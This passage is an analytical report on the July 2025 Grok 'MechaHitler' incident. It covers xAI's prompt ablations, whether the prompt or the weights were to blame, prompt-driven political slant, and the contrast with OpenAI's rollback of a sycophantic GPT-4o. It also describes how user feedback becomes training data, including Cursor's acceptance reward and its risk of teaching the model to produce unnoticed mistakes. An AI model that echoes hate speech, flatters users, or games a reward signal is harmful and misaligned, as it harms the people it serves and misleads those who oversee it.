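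Reporters first suspected a recent addition to the system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a weekend update that added an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as Grok could substantiate them. xAI removed the instruction on Tuesday, July 8.

Late that Friday, xAI blamed a different set of instructions. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported, a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 had added text that xAI no longer meant to use. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the company's statement, lists 11 instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see how the answers change, and found three lines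 responsible:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce any views already in the thread, including hate speech. If someone in the thread posted a slur, the instruction to reflect the tone applied to that post too. Grok's own earlier replies could also become part of the text it was supposed to match.

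The instructions were live for about 16 hours, until xAI disabled Grok on X at 3:13 pm on July 8. xAI's engineers then deleted the instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the problematic threads. The company also added monitoring and said it would publish the new prompt.

The timing supports this account over the reporters' first theory. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* notes that Grok still answered political questions in a neutral tone on July 7, although the weekend line was already public. By Tuesday morning in Poland, within hours of the software change, it was answering similar questions with crude insults. The weekend line may still have made the other instructions more harmful, a possibility xAI's statement doesn't address.

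### Did the prompt cause the posts?

xAI's statement, which BOOM's *Grok pulled offline, then reappears* also quotes, called the faulty update "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in the sense that the update didn't change any weights. xAI also said that its other services using Grok models were unaffected, which is what one would expect if the added text had triggered the posts.

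But the ablations kept the weights fixed. In the notation used earlier, xAI compared

p(y | thread, with the three lines; θ_Grok) and p(y | thread, without them; θ_Grok)

where y is an antisemitic reply. A large difference shows that the lines mattered for this model. To find out whether the model mattered, xAI would have had to give the same lines and threads to models with other weights, and it reported no such test.

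None of the 11 instructions mentions Hitler or Jews. They called for a blunt, engaging reply in the tone of the thread, and Grok's weights determined how likely that reply was to be antisemitic. Given the same instructions, another model might have been blunt about politics and still refused to join in the antisemitism. Under the persona selection model described earlier, the instructions made Grok more likely to act as one of the characters it had learned.

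Musk blamed the model the day after xAI's statement. In a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was complaining that he couldn't avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler" at the same time, which is a different problem from the one xAI had investigated, but his post still contradicts the idea that the model was irrelevant.

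Outside experts also suspected the training data. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that a model can talk about conspiracy theories only if it was trained on them. He is probably right, but any large web crawl contains conspiracy theories, so this doesn't distinguish Grok from its competitors. Grok's training text also included posts from X, according to CBS News, and Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used them. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a researcher named Messing accepts that the training data may have become more hateful over time, but according to the article, this wouldn't explain such a sudden change after one update.

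The best comparison with other models comes from the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and later tested six leading models on antisemitic and extremist material. Grok was the worst at recognising and countering it, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. This suggests that Grok's training had left it with weaker resistance to such material, but the evidence is indirect because the test covered a later period and didn't use the July instructions.

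ChatGPT's prompt had long told the model to match the user's tone, apparently without a comparable scandal. This is only a hint, because the two chatbots were used very differently. ChatGPT mostly talks to one person in private, while users on X were competing to get the most shocking reply out of Grok and sharing the results.

A prompt can make even a well-trained model behave badly, as Tice and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 showed. But their prompt explicitly asked for bad behaviour, whereas Grok's asked only for bluntness and a matching tone. The July instructions triggered the posts, but only because Grok's training had made such replies easy to elicit.

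### How precisely a prompt can steer a model

The *New York Times* tested Grok's prompts more systematically. According to The Decoder, Times reporters used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different times. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Editing the prompt was therefore enough to give the public version a political slant.

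The edits didn't move every answer in the intended direction. The *Times*, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), reported that by July 11 the updates had pushed more than half of the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A short instruction applies to every question, but its effect on each answer depends on the model's weights.

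Web search can also bring a model's old posts back into its context. When people asked the newly released Grok 4 about its identity, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler posts. The faulty instructions had been deleted, but the articles and screenshots that resulted from them were still available. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about itself, and later added "even when asked". xAI also told Grok not to base its opinions on Musk's public statements, but described this instruction as temporary. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), xAI was already working on "a fix to the underlying model".

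### Restoring weights compared with editing a prompt

| | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | GPT-4o's weights, through new post-training | The prompt, which gained 11 old instructions |
| How it reached users | A release over two days | One software update at about 11 pm |
| Where it applied | ChatGPT conversations using the new version | Grok's replies on X |
| What outsiders could see | The answers and a leaked prompt, but not the reward signals | The answers and a published prompt, but not the added instructions |
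| First response | A new system prompt, about two days after full release | Switching Grok off on X, after 16 hours |
| Final repair | Return to the previous weights, in about 24 hours | Deletion of the instructions |

A prompt edit takes effect quickly, so it can fix a problem fast but can also spread a mistake fast. xAI normally tests a new model before connecting it to X, then tests the combined system with its prompt, but the July update bypassed the intended prompt. OpenAI's update went through a much longer review but still failed because no test covered the relevant behaviour.

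The two repairs also left the models in different states. OpenAI's Sunday prompt edit counteracted the sycophantic weights but left them in use, so a long conversation or a user's own instructions could have brought the flattery back. Restoring the old weights removed the new tendency completely. For Grok, deleting the instructions restored the earlier prompt, but any tendency those instructions had brought out remained in the weights. Changing that tendency would have required more training, which risked new side effects.

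Outsiders found it hard to tell which kind of failure they were looking at, since both appear as strange answers, and the companies' early statements didn't help much. OpenAI's McLaughlin pointed to a system message when the cause was training. In its first statement, quoted in PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025), xAI talked about updating the model "where training could be improved". Three days later, it blamed the prompt. An outsider who obtains a prompt can at least run it again, as the *Times* did. Reward signals are harder to investigate because testing them means repeating the training.

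### When users' words become training data

During the July incident, many people compared Grok to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive in 2016 after users of Twitter (now X) set out to corrupt it. 80,000 Hours describes Tay as learning live from the internet. Grok didn't need to learn this way, because the hostile posts were already in its context.

Typing to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini doesn't change their weights. Even the "memory" that some chatbots keep between conversations is usually a set of stored notes or past chats that the software puts back into the context. A user's words affect the weights only if the provider saves the conversation, selects it for training, trains the model and deploys the result. The provider can fine-tune the model on the best saved answers, turn two competing answers into a preference pair, or use ratings as a reward, as OpenAI did in April.

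The rules for training on conversations depend mainly on whether the customer is a consumer or a business. Under OpenAI's terms in 2025, the company could train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they turned this off in the settings. By default, it didn't train on data from business accounts or its API. Even if users had opted out, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, an exception they could easily miss.

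Anthropic used to leave consumers' chats out of training unless they gave permission or sent feedback. In August 2025 it announced that it would ask users of its free and individual paid plans to choose, with permission switched on by default. It would keep new chats for up to five years if the user agreed and for 30 days otherwise. The change didn't cover its business plans or programming interface. Google also used consumers' Gemini chats to improve its products, depending on their activity settings, but promised not to train its general models on the data of companies using Workspace, its office software, without permission. Providers revise these terms, so an organisation needs to check its current contract and whether its staff use personal accounts for work.

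A few products go through the whole cycle quickly. The coding company Cursor described one in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion or ignore it. The company gave an example of a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

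0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent unless it has at least a 25% chance of being useful. Cursor deployed new weights, collected users' reactions and prepared the next training step within about two hours, and did this several times a day. The model handled over 400 million requests daily. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

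Acceptance is probably a better reward for code suggestions than a thumbs-up is for personal advice, because a programmer can often see at once whether an edit is the one they wanted. But programmers also accept code with mistakes they haven't noticed, and a model trained on their choices could learn to make more of these mistakes. With updates every few hours, such a fault could reach all users long before anyone traced it to the reward.
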